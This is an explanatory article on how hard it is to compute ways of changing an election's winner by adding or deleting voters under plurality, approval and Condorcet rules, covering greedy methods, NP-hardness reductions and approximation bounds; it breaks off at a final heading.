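# Changing an election's result by adding or deleting voters: how hard the problem is to compute

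## What does it mean to control an election through turnout?

Electoral control is the attempt to change who wins an election by altering its structure, without changing any voter's preferences. An outside agent, whom researchers call the chair, may tamper with the list of candidates, the districts or the electorate. In control through turnout, the chair changes only the electorate, by bringing in people who would have stayed away or keeping away people who would have voted. Computational social choice, a field that combines computer science with the theory of collective decisions, studies how much computation the chair needs to work out whom to add or remove. The amount depends heavily on the voting rule and on what the chair wants.

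Take a society with seven voting members that must fill one post from four candidates, a, b, c and d. Zorn (2025), in *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections*, a doctoral thesis from Düsseldorf, works with these seven ballots, each of which ranks the candidates from best to worst:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a, d, c, b |
| 3 | c, b, a, d |
| 4 | d, c, b, a |
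| 5 | b, a, c, d |
| 6 and 7 | b, a, d, c |

Under plurality, where each voter gives one point to a favourite, b wins with three points against two for a and one each for c and d. Suppose two more members, who rank the candidates exactly as voters 1 and 2 do, stayed at home. If a friend of a drives them to the meeting, a wins by four points to three, though nobody has changed their mind. The friend could also have kept two of b's three supporters away, which would leave a with two points and everyone else with one. Someone who only wants to stop b from winning outright could force a tie by adding one voter for a or keeping one of b's supporters away.

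These moves are simplified versions of familiar ones. Registration drives and rides to the polls add voters, and voter suppression removes them. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, mention targeted get-out-the-vote advertisements and a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when some malcontent students are absent. In an online vote among software agents, an operator who blocks some agents' connections deletes voters, and one who runs extra copies of an agent adds them. The model treats honest and dishonest versions of the same act alike, so a lift to the polling station and a fake account each count as one added voter. It also assumes that the act works, so everyone the chair brings in votes as expected.

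### The rules that turn ballots into winners

The two absent members decide the society's election only because the society uses plurality. Most other rules use more than each voter's first choice, so the same seven rankings can produce other winners.

Plurality is the simplest of the point-scoring rules. In k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of the top k candidates in their ranking, so plurality is 1-approval. In k-veto, each voter gives one point to everyone except the bottom k, and 1-veto is usually just called veto. With four candidates, 2-approval and 2-veto are the same rule. With more candidates they differ, because a voter supports only two candidates under 2-approval but all except two under 2-veto. The Borda rule uses the whole ranking. With m candidates, a voter gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second and so on down to zero, which in the society's election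 means 3, 2, 1 and 0.

In approval voting, each voter approves of any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A ranking does not show which candidates a voter approves of, so the example also assumes that voters 1 and 2 approve of everyone but b, voter 3 approves only of c, voter 4 approves of c and d, and the last three approve only of b.

Finally, under the Condorcet rule, a candidate wins by beating every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, where each voter sides with whichever of the two they rank higher. Some elections have no such candidate, called the Condorcet winner. In the society's election, b beats a by 5 to 2, a beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats b by 4 to 3. Nobody wins, because these three form a cycle and d loses to both a and b.

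| Rule | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | b |
| 2-approval | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | a |
| Veto | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | a |
| Borda | 13 | 12 | 8 | 9 | a |
| Approval, with the yeses above | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | c |
| Condorcet (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |

Suppose the chair adds the two absent members again, this time under approval voting and Condorcet. If they approve of the same three candidates as voters 1 and 2, then a rises from two approvals to four, but c rises from four to six and still wins. Under Condorcet, a still loses to b, though only by 5 to 4. Under plurality, each added voter gives one point to one candidate. Under rules that take more of a voter's preferences into account, the chair has to accept the whole ballot, including the parts that help a rival, and this causes much of the difficulty in choosing which voters to add.

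### The four problems

Researchers state the chair's task as a yes-or-no question about a given election. There are four such questions, because the chair can add or delete voters and can aim to make a candidate win (constructive control) or to stop a candidate from winning (destructive control). Constructive control is abbreviated CCAV when the chair adds voters and CCDV when the chair deletes them, and destructive control is likewise DCAV or DCDV. The definitions below paraphrase those of Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, who took their wording from the paper that began the subject.

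| Problem | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| CCAV | Candidates; the favoured candidate p; a list V of registered voters; a list W of unregistered voters; a budget k, no larger than the number of voters in W | Is there a set of at most k voters from W whose registration makes p the only winner? |
| DCAV | The same, with a candidate to be stopped in place of p | Is there a set of at most k voters from W whose registration leaves that candidate not the only winner? |
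| CCDV | Candidates; the favoured candidate p; a list V of voters; a budget k, no larger than the number of voters in V | Is there a set of at most k voters in V whose removal makes p the only winner? |
| DCDV | The same, with a candidate to be stopped in place of p | Is there a set of at most k voters in V whose removal leaves that candidate not the only winner? |

"Registered" means only that the person will vote anyway, and "unregistered" means that the person won't vote unless the chair adds them. Since the limit is "at most k", the chair may do nothing, so the answer is yes whenever the election already has the result the chair wants.

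The input contains one entry per voter. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* that this convention matches real elections, in which people cast ballots one at a time. It also determines the size of the input, against which a procedure's running time is measured. A compact input could record a million identical ballots as one ranking and the number 1,000,000, and a procedure that handles the ballots one by one would then look slow relative to so short an input. With one entry per ballot, the input grows with the number of voters.

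The table uses the phrase "the only winner" because the founding paper on control defined success that way. Researchers call this the unique-winner model. In the nonunique-winner model, the favoured candidate only has to be among the winners, and destructive control succeeds only if the despised candidate is not among them. In the earlier plurality election, a chair with a budget of one can add a vote for a and make the score three all. If the chair supports a, this succeeds in the nonunique-winner model but fails in the unique-winner model. If the chair opposes b, it succeeds only in the unique-winner model, because b still wins but no longer wins alone.

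Faliszewski and colleagues regard the choice between the two models as largely a matter of taste and of respect for the first papers, and they use unique winners for control so that results remain comparable. Others, such as Zorn, use nonunique winners, and Menton and Singh state all four voter problems in that form in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012). A reader comparing two results therefore has to check which model each uses. The tie-handling rule can also change a problem's difficulty. Hemaspaandra and colleagues studied a form of control in which the chair splits the voters into two groups that each nominate candidates for a final round. Under plurality, that problem is easy if tied nominees are all eliminated and hard if they are all promoted.

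The two models also connect constructive and destructive control. Suppose the rule always produces at least one winner, as plurality and Borda do. Then a candidate fails to win alone exactly when some rival wins or ties for first. The chair can therefore find out whether destructive control can succeed in the unique-winner sense by checking, for each rival, whether constructive control can succeed in the nonunique-winner sense. With four candidates, that takes three checks. Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe that, for such rules, stopping a candidate is thus never much harder than helping one, provided that the constructive problem allows ties.

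### A chair who knows every vote

In all four problems, the chair knows every ballot in advance, including those of people who have not yet decided to turn up. This is a strong assumption for a national election. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that it is sometimes close to true. In a computer science department, they write, most people know after endless discussions where each colleague stands.

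Their other defence is logical, and it applies only to results that show a problem to be hard. A more general model would allow the chair's information to be of any quality, from complete knowledge to a vague forecast, and would include fully informed chairs as special cases. A procedure that solved every case quickly would also solve those special cases quickly, so if they are hard, the general problem is at least as hard. Results that show a problem to be easy don't carry over in this way, because a fast procedure for a chair who knows every vote may be useless to one who has to guess. The argument also guarantees nothing about models that exclude full knowledge, and researchers have studied chairs with less information separately.

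Control differs in this and other respects from manipulation and bribery. Zorn distinguishes the three by who acts and what they act on. In manipulation, voters misreport their own preferences. In the plurality election, voters 1 and 2 like b least, and they could force a tie between d and b at three points each by putting d first instead of a. In bribery, an outside agent with a limited budget changes votes. Bribing one supporter of b to vote for a would make a the winner by three points to two, because b loses the point that a gains. The chair would have to add two voters or delete two to make a the sole winner. Under control, the ballots are fixed, and the chair decides only which ones are counted.

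### Measuring difficulty

A chair could always try every permitted set of voters and count the votes each time. With seven voters, this takes moments. But if the chair may add up to 50 of 1,000 absent voters, there are roughly 10^85 sets of exactly 50, too many for any computer to check. How hard the problem is depends on whether a cleverer method can avoid this search.

Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if some method solves it in polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps, even on the worst input of a given size, stays below some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. If the number of steps grows with the cube of the input size, doubling the input makes the method take about eight times as long, whereas a method that tries all subsets of the voters takes twice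 as long for each voter added.

NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find the proof quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check such a list pair by pair, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. In the four control problems, the proof of a yes answer is a list of at most k voters, which one can check by adding or removing those voters and counting the ballots. Counting is fast for plurality, approval, the other point-scoring rules and Condorcet, so all four problems are in NP under each of these rules.

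To compare the difficulty of two problems, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. For example, adding one registered voter who ranks p first turns any instance of CCAV under plurality in the nonunique-winner model into an instance in the unique-winner model. Scores are whole numbers, so p at least ties in the old election exactly when p is at least one point ahead in the new one. In the society's election, with a in the place of p and a budget of one, the three-all tie becomes a four-to-three win. A fast method for the unique-winner problem therefore gives one for the nonunique-winner problem, so if the nonunique-winner problem had no fast method, the unique-winner problem could have none either.

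A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook and Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Because reductions can be chained, proving that another problem is NP-hard takes only one reduction, which must translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. A proof that a control problem is hard therefore builds an election, often a contrived one, in which the chair could succeed only by solving a puzzle about logic or sets.

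As the same blog post explains, a fast method for any one of the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems would give a fast method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the open question of whether P equals NP. Most specialists expect that it does not, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says he is 96% confident of this. Even if P and NP differ, NP-complete problems may not need exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture which implied that the logical-formula problem does need exponential time. The refutation does not help a chair in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a formula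 that large.

### Immune, vulnerable, resistant

Researchers use these classes to sort voting rules by how well they withstand a given type of control. A rule is immune if the permitted action can never turn a candidate who is not the only winner into the only winner (or, for destructive control, the reverse). Otherwise, it is susceptible. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if the chair's yes-or-no question is in P, and resistant if that question is NP-hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues require the question to be NP-complete instead of NP-hard, but the two definitions are equivalent for rules whose winners are quick to compute.

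The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) gives an example of immunity. Under the Condorcet rule, a chair cannot make a losing candidate win by adding other candidates, because a candidate who fails to beat everyone in the present field will also fail in a larger one. None of the rules defined above is immune to control through turnout. In the society's plurality election, for example, all four kinds of control can succeed, two constructive and two destructive.

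A voting rule is susceptible to constructive control by adding voters exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by deleting them. If adding a group of voters makes p the only winner, then deleting that group from the enlarged electorate stops p from being the only winner. The same argument links constructive control by deleting voters with destructive control by adding them. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state this as a theorem and omit the proof as too easy. These equivalences concern only whether control is possible, not how hard it is to compute. Under several rules, one problem in a pair is in P while the other is NP-complete.

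To change the result, a chair needs to know which voters to add or delete. The 1992 definition of vulnerability required only a quick way to decide whether a successful plan exists, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues added a stricter label, certifiably vulnerable, for voting rules under which a polynomial-time method also finds a smallest set of voters to add or delete. Every vulnerability to voter control that they prove is of this stricter kind.

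### Where the question came from

Computational difficulty was first studied as a barrier to manipulation, in which a voter misreports their preferences to get a better result. A theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite from the 1970s shows, roughly, that under every reasonable rule for three or more candidates, some voter will sometimes gain by doing this. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed making such opportunities hard to find. They gave a rule under which winners can be computed efficiently, but working out how to exploit knowledge of the other votes is NP-complete. They also found that many standard rules lack this protection.

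The first half of that result is as necessary as the second, because a rule so complicated that nobody can determine the winner would frustrate election officials as well as manipulators. The mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed such a rule in 1876. It elects whichever candidate would become a Condorcet winner after the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that determining the winner under this rule is NP-hard.

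In 1992 the same three researchers turned from dishonest voters to dishonest organisers in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* They examined seven ways of changing an election's structure, including adding and deleting voters, under plurality and Condorcet voting, and considered only a chair who wants a particular candidate to win. They found plurality vulnerable to both adding and deleting voters, and Condorcet resistant to both, meaning that the chair's problem is NP-hard. Plurality, the most widely used rule, therefore does worse on this measure than Condorcet, which sometimes elects nobody. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of each size, and it may not protect an actual election.

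Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe added the destructive versions, at a conference in 2005 and in a journal article in 2007, and extended the analysis to approval voting. They anticipated the objection that a rational chair would rather choose the winner than merely exclude someone, and replied that exclusion may be feasible where choosing the winner is not. Their results support this. Approval voting, like Condorcet, is resistant to constructive control by adding and by deleting voters, but plurality, Condorcet and approval are all vulnerable to both destructive forms. Under Condorcet and approval, a chair who knows the votes can therefore quickly find the fewest voters to add or delete to deny a candidate sole victory, while the corresponding problem of securing sole victory for a favourite is NP-complete.

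## When can the chair find the best plan quickly?

Under plurality, the chair can find the smallest successful plan for any of the four problems with little more than a count of first-place votes. The methods are greedy, which means they repeatedly take the most useful step available and never undo a choice. Greedy methods often miss the best solution, so each one needs an argument that no other plan would add or delete fewer voters.

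### Making a candidate win under plurality

Suppose 40 voters rank p first, 45 rank a first and 43 rank b first. To make p the only winner, the chair adds absent voters who rank p first, one at a time, until p leads. Six are enough, because p then has 46. Fewer than six cannot work, because each added voter raises p's score by at most one and cannot lower a's. If fewer than six absent voters rank p first, p cannot become the only winner, however many voters the chair is allowed to add.

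The chair can reach the same result by deleting voters. For each rival with at least as many first places as p, the chair removes that rival's supporters until the rival is one point behind p. This means removing six of a's voters and four of b's, which leaves both rivals with 39 points. All ten deletions are necessary, because each takes a point from only one candidate, and removing p's own voters would mean more deletions. The method fails only if p has no first places, because no rival's score can then fall below p's.

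In general, write s(x) for the number of voters who rank x first. If p is not yet the sole winner, the two smallest plans have these sizes:

- Adding takes s(x) − s(p) + 1 voters, where x is the strongest rival.
- Deleting takes the sum of s(x) − s(p) + 1 over every rival x with s(x) ≥ s(p).

A crowded field therefore requires more deletions but no more additions. If a fourth candidate had 42 first places, the chair would still need to add only six voters but would have to delete 13. In the nonunique-winner model, where p only has to tie for first, the "+ 1" disappears, and the original example takes five additions or eight deletions.

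### Stopping a candidate under plurality

A chair who only wants to stop a from winning alone needs to add or delete just two voters, compared with the six or ten needed to make p win. Adding two voters for b ties a and b at 45, and deleting two of a's voters ties them at 43.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues call the method for adding voters "smart greedy" and the one for deleting them "dumb greedy". When adding voters, the chair ranks the rivals by how far they trail a, closest first, picks the first with enough absent supporters to close the gap, and adds just enough of them to close it. The closest rival may not have enough. For example, if one supporter of b and five supporters of p stayed at home, the chair has to add p's five, which brings p level with a at 45. Adding b's supporter as well would not help, because a single rival has to catch a.

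Deleting voters requires no such check. Removing one of a's voters cuts a's lead over every rival by one, and removing any other voter cuts none of those leads. The chair therefore finds the closest rival and removes as many of a's voters as the gap requires.

### One rival at a time

The same approach works for Condorcet and approval voting. Let c be the candidate whom the chair wants to stop. For each rival i, the chair measures c's lead over i and identifies the ballots that would reduce it:

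| Rule | c's lead over i | Voters worth adding | Voters worth deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places for c minus first places for i | Those who rank i first | Those who rank c first |
| Condorcet | Voters who prefer c to i minus voters who prefer i to c | Those who prefer i to c | Those who prefer c to i |
| Approval | Approvals of c minus approvals of i | Those who approve of i but not c | Those who approve of c but not i |

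Each of these voters reduces c's lead over i by exactly one, and no other voter reduces it, so the minimum number of voters needed to bring i level with c equals the lead. When deleting voters, the chair picks the rival over whom c has the smallest lead. When adding voters, the chair first rules out every rival for whom the pool contains too few useful voters, then picks the rival over whom c has the smallest lead among the rest. If no rival remains, adding voters cannot stop c.

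One of Hemaspaandra and colleagues' examples for Condorcet has seven voters. Two rank the candidates c, a, b, and the other five rank them c, b, a; b, a, c; b, c, a; a, b, c; and a, c, b. Candidate c beats both a and b by 4 to 3 and is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the chair deletes the voter with the ranking b, c, a. Candidate c then beats b by a wider margin, 4 to 2, but ties with a at 3 each. Since a Condorcet winner must beat every other candidate, c no longer wins.

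In the seven-member society's approval election, c won with four approvals, against three each for b and d and two for a. Deleting voter 3, who approves only of c, produces a three-way tie between b, c and d. Adding the two absent members would still leave c the winner, because both approve of a, c and d. Their votes would increase c's lead over b and leave its leads over a and d unchanged.

These destructive problems are easy because the chair needs only one rival to catch up. With m candidates, the chair tries m − 1 rivals, and each attempt takes one pass through the ballots and a subtraction. A chair who wants p to win has to overcome every rival with the same set of voters, so the chair can no longer handle the rivals separately. Under Condorcet, an added voter with the ranking a, p, b helps p against b but hurts p against a. Under approval, an added voter who approves of p and a helps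 p against b but leaves p's margin against a unchanged. Plurality avoids this difficulty because adding a supporter of p helps p equally against every rival, while deleting a rival's supporter helps p against that rival alone.

Trying each rival in turn is fast only if the chair can quickly work out how to make a given rival tie with the candidate it wants to defeat. Under Schulze voting, which compares candidates through chains of head-to-head results, destructive control by adding or deleting voters is also hard.

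### How the four problems relate

Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule "strongly voiced" if it always elects someone. Under such a rule, finding a way to stop a candidate from winning alone is never much harder than finding a way to make a candidate win or tie, because the smallest destructive plan is the smallest plan that lets some rival win or tie. In the plurality example, b needs two added voters to at least tie with the leader, a, and p needs five, so stopping a takes two. With deletion, b needs two voters removed and p needs eight, so stopping a again takes two. So unless P equals NP, a strongly voiced rule cannot be resistant to destructive control if the corresponding constructive problem, with ties allowed, is easy. Under approval voting, the destructive problem is easy even though the constructive one is hard.

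Both conditions matter. Condorcet is not strongly voiced, and in the seven-voter example one deletion can stop c from winning, but no single deletion can make a or b the winner. If the constructive problem required a sole winner, the chair would miss plans that end in a tie. In the plurality example, with at most two additions, the chair can stop a from winning alone but cannot make b or p the sole winner.

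Adding and deleting voters undo each other, so a voting system is susceptible to CCAV exactly when it is susceptible to DCDV, and to CCDV exactly when it is susceptible to DCAV. Under approval voting, for example, one voter might approve only of c and another only of a. If only c's supporter is registered, adding the other voter ends c's sole victory, so approval voting is susceptible to DCAV. If both are registered, deleting a's supporter makes c the sole winner, so it is also susceptible to CCDV.

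The link does not preserve the size of a plan. After the chair adds six supporters of p in the plurality example, p leads a by 46 to 45. Deleting all six would restore the old result, but deleting one is enough to end p's sole victory. Adding and deleting can also differ in difficulty when the aim stays the same. Under 3-approval, for example, constructive control is easy by adding voters but hard by deleting them.

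### From a yes to a plan

All the methods above give the chair a list of voters, although vulnerability only requires a fast way to tell whether a suitable list exists. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) proved in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* that, in all four voter problems and under any voting rule, a chair who can quickly tell whether such a list exists can also quickly find one.

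Their procedure turns a method for answering the question into a method for finding the plan. For CCAV, it works as follows:

1. Ask whether p can win with the full budget k. If the answer is no, stop.
2. Pick any absent voter w, and ask whether p can win if w is already registered and the budget is k − 1.
3. If the answer is yes, some successful plan includes w, so register w and reduce the budget by one. If it is no, every successful plan leaves w out, so remove w from the pool.
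4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget or the pool runs out.

In the plurality example with a budget of six, the procedure keeps the first p-voter it considers because p can still win with five more additions. It discards any b-voter because, after adding one, five more additions would not be enough for p to win. Deletion works the same way, with the chair checking each registered voter in turn. In the destructive versions, the chair instead checks whether a given candidate can still be kept from winning.

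If the chair first finds the smallest budget for which the answer is yes, the procedure produces a smallest plan. The label "certifiably vulnerable" originally required this, though later papers often dropped the requirement. With 1,000 absent voters, the chair can find that budget in about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets, then build the plan with at most about 1,000 more. Any rule that is vulnerable to one of these four kinds of control is therefore certifiably vulnerable to it in the original sense.

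Finding a successful plan can be harder than deciding whether one exists. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton showed this for manipulation, bribery and control by splitting the voters into two groups. For each, they constructed a voting rule under which it is easy to compute the winners and to decide whether a successful plan exists, but no polynomial-time method always finds one when it does. The proofs assume that P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems in which both yes and no answers have quickly checkable proofs. This holds if factoring large whole numbers is hard.

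A voting rule designed for the manipulation problem shows how it can be easy to tell that a successful plan exists but hard to find one. The candidates' names encode a logical formula from a certain collection. Every formula in the collection has a solution, and a computer can quickly check whether a formula belongs to it, but no fast method finds solutions to all of them. Each voter's ranking also encodes a proposed solution, and a candidate wins only if someone who ranks that candidate first has proposed a correct one. A single manipulator can always make p win, so deciding whether manipulation can succeed is trivial, but finding the right ballot requires solving the formula.

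This trick doesn't work for adding or deleting voters, because once the chair has decided about one voter, the remaining problem is a smaller one of the same kind. The rules in these proofs are contrived, and no society would adopt them. For ordinary rules, nearly every proof that a chair, briber or manipulator can quickly recognise an opportunity also gives a fast way to exploit it.

### Are the four problems really distinct?

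Researchers have sometimes analysed one control problem twice under two names. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2024), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, compared 44 standard types of control, including the four voter problems in both winner models. Two types are identical under a rule if they have the same answer on every input. Earlier work had found seven pairs that are identical under every rule, and Carleton and colleagues proved there are no others. All seven involve destructive control by splitting the candidates into groups, so none includes a voter problem.

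Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* that a constructive type and a destructive type are never identical under any voting rule. For the voter problems, the proof uses only one candidate, one voter, a budget of zero and, for adding, an empty pool. The chair cannot change the election, so the constructive answer is yes if the candidate wins, and the destructive answer is yes if the candidate does not.

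They also showed that, for each of the four voter problems, the unique-winner and nonunique-winner versions are identical exactly when the rule never elects more than one candidate. Every result about these problems therefore holds for both versions under Condorcet. The versions differ under plurality and approval voting, which allow ties.

Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* that identical answers to two problems do not guarantee that plans are equally easy to find for both. This concern does not arise for the two winner models under a rule with at most one winner, because winning and winning alone are then the same, so the same plans succeed in both.

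Deleting voters and deleting candidates both take an election, a candidate and a limit as input, but under plurality each can succeed where the other fails. Suppose six voters rank a first, three each rank b, c and d first, and all nine of the others put a last. With a limit of two, a chair who wants to stop a can remove c and d. Their supporters all prefer b to a, so b wins by nine votes to six. Removing two voters instead leaves a ahead by at least four votes to three. But if a leads b by two votes to one in a two-candidate election, removing one of a's voters forces a tie, while removing b leaves a as the sole winner.

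Under approval voting, whenever the chair can stop someone from winning alone by deleting candidates, the chair can also do so by deleting voters. Removing a candidate never changes anyone else's approvals, so it cannot end a sole victory. Deleting candidates therefore works only when that person was already not winning alone, in which case deleting no voters works too.

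## Why is it hard to make a candidate win under approval voting?

A chair who wants p to win an approval election should add only voters who approve of p, because anyone else can only help p's rivals. Most of these voters will also approve of some rivals, and adding them does not help p against those rivals. The chair therefore needs a small group of voters in which each rival is missing from enough ballots. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete, by turning a well-known puzzle about sets into an election.

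### Triples that must not overlap

Exact Cover by Three-Sets is a standard NP-complete problem. The input is 3k elements and a list of triples of those elements, and the task is to decide whether some k of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

Take k = 3, with nine elements a to i and five triples. To build the election, make each element a rival of p and each triple an unregistered voter, who approves of p and the three rivals in the triple:

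| Unregistered voter | Approves of p and |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, d, e |
| 3 | d, e, f |
| 4 | f, g, h |
| 5 | g, h, i |

There is one registered voter, who approves of all nine rivals and not of p. The chair may add up to three voters.

At the start, p has no approvals and each rival has one. If the chair adds three voters, p has three approvals, so every rival must finish with at most two. Each rival can therefore gain at most one approval, so no rival may appear in two of the chosen triples. Three triples that do not overlap contain nine different rivals, so they are an exact cover. Voters 1, 3 and 5 have such triples, and adding them gives p three approvals and every rival two. If the chair adds voters 1, 2 and 4 instead, c gains two approvals and ties with p at three.

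Adding fewer than three voters never makes p the sole winner. If the chair adds two, p has two approvals, so no rival may gain any, but each added voter approves of three rivals. If the chair adds one, p has one approval and every rival has at least one. The chair can therefore make p the sole winner exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The same construction works for any k of at least 2. The election has 3k rivals, k − 2 registered voters who approve of every rival but not of p, and a budget of k. After k additions, p has k approvals and a rival who appears in t of the chosen triples has k − 2 + t, so p wins outright only if t is at most 1 for every rival. The k triples have 3k places for 3k rivals, so each rival must then appear exactly once. With fewer than k additions, p can win only if no rival gains an approval, which is impossible if the chair adds anyone. If p only needs to tie,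 the same result holds with k − 1 registered voters.

This election has one ballot per triple and a few more, so a computer can construct it in polynomial time. CCAV is therefore NP-hard. It is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

The example also shows why the chair cannot simply pick voters one at a time. All five unregistered voters look equally useful at first, since each approves of p and three rivals. But once the chair adds voter 2, no plan with three voters can succeed. Such a plan needs an added voter who approves of a, and voter 1 is the only one available. Voters 1 and 2 both approve of c, so the plan cannot include both.

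### Deleting voters

For CCDV, Hemaspaandra and colleagues again create one voter for each triple, but these voters are registered and approve only of the three rivals in their triple. The construction also includes an equal number of voters who approve of p and of whichever rivals are needed to give all the candidates the same number of approvals at the start.

The example has five triple voters and five supporters of p. Three of the supporters approve of everyone, one approves of p, a, b and i, and one approves only of p. Every candidate has five approvals, and the chair may delete up to three voters.

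Deleting a supporter of p takes one approval from p and at most one from each rival, so it cannot put p ahead of anyone. The chair has to delete triple voters, and every rival has to lose at least one approval. Three deletions remove nine approvals, so each of the nine rivals must lose exactly one. Deleting voters 1, 3 and 5 leaves p with five approvals and every rival with four.

Overlapping triples cause a different problem when the chair deletes voters than when the chair adds them, where a rival who appears in two triples catches up with p. Deleting two voters who both approve of the same rival puts that rival further behind p, but the second approval removed is wasted, and some other rival keeps all five approvals. For example, deleting voters 1, 2 and 4 takes two approvals from c and none from i, who still ties with p.

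### Settling for a plan that is nearly the smallest

Both problems are hard only because the chair can add or delete a limited number of voters. Without that limit, the chair could add every absent voter who approves of p, or delete every registered voter who does not. Each of these changes either widens p's margin over a given rival or leaves it unchanged, so if p still doesn't win after all of them, no plan can work. The chair can therefore quickly find a working plan whenever one exists, although it may add or delete many more voters than necessary. Under Condorcet voting, by contrast, finding a working plan of any size is NP-hard.

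Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, point out that a campaign may accept a plan somewhat larger than the smallest one. If a fast method always came close to the smallest plan, NP-hardness would offer little protection. Computer scientists measure closeness by an approximation ratio. A method has ratio 2 if, on every input, its plan is at most twice the size of the smallest.

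Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always come within a fixed ratio of the best solution. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every road has a camera on at least one end. Repeatedly picking a road with no camera and putting one at both ends uses at most twice the minimum, because any solution needs a camera on at least one end of each picked road, and no two picked roads share a junction. This ratio stays the same however large the city is. For approval voting, the best guarantee a fast algorithm can give gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

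### The problem as a covering program

Bui and colleagues write the chair's task as a covering integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which whole-number choices must meet a list of minimum requirements at the lowest cost. For CCAV, the chair first discards any absent voter who does not approve of p. For each remaining voter v, let x_v be 1 if the chair adds v and 0 otherwise. The program is then:

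- Minimise the sum of x_v over all these voters.
- For each rival c with at least as many approvals as p, the sum of x_v over the voters who do not approve of c must be at least score(c) − score(p) + 1.

A voter who approves of both p and c raises both scores equally, so only voters who do not approve of c count towards the requirement for c. Every added voter approves of p, so no rival can gain on p, and there is no requirement for rivals who start behind.

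Suppose p has 40 approvals, a has 42, b has 41, c has 40 and d has 30. The chair needs to add at least three voters who approve of p but not a, two who approve of p but not b, and one who approves of p but not c, and can ignore d. A voter who approves only of p counts towards all three requirements, while one who approves of p and a counts towards those for b and c.

For CCDV, the requirements are the same numbers, but the chair chooses which voters to delete from the registered voters who do not approve of p. Each deleted voter counts towards the requirement for c if they approve of c.

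Bui and colleagues did not know of a similar translation in an earlier paper, *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017). In it, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues turned each voter who does not approve of p into the set of candidates that voter does approve of. In their model, p only has to tie for first place, so the requirement for c is score(c) − score(p), without the extra 1. They were looking for exact methods for elections with few candidates. Bui and colleagues credit Brelsford's 2007 master's thesis with beginning the study of approximation for control problems. The thesis showed, among other things, that control by adding candidates under plurality has no approximation method unless P equals NP.

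### Why a greedy method comes within a logarithm

The program leads to a simple greedy method. At each step, the chair adds the voter who counts towards the most unmet requirements, and stops when all are met.

To see how far this can be from the smallest plan, let q be the size of that plan and r the number of rivals with a requirement. The shortfall is the sum of all unmet requirements. In the example with 42, 41 and 40 approvals, it starts at 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

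1. The shortfall starts at no more than q × r, because q voters are enough to remove it and each voter reduces it by at most r.
2. At any later point, the members of the smallest plan whom the chair has not yet added would together remove all of the remaining shortfall. There are at most q of them, so at least one would remove a share of 1/q or more. The greedy choice removes at least as much.
3. Each addition therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/q of the shortfall. After about q ln r additions, where ln is the natural logarithm, the shortfall has shrunk by a factor of at least r, from at most q × r to at most q.
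4. Every further addition removes at least one unit, so at most q more are needed.

The total is about q(1 + ln r). A more careful count gives a ratio of H(r) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r, which is never more than 1 + ln r. Kolliopoulos and Young attribute this ratio to Dobson in *Approximation Algorithms for Covering/Packing Integer Programs*. Bui and colleagues use a newer guarantee by Kolliopoulos and Young, which also grows with the logarithm of r and still holds when voters have different weights.

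In the election with nine rivals, each rival starts one approval ahead of p, so each requirement is 2 and the shortfall is 18. Every unregistered voter leaves out six rivals, so three voters can meet the requirements only if every omission reduces the shortfall. All five voters tie at the first step, and a chair who chooses voter 2 adds four voters in total, which is one more than necessary but within the guaranteed maximum of eight.

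### Why no fast method does much better

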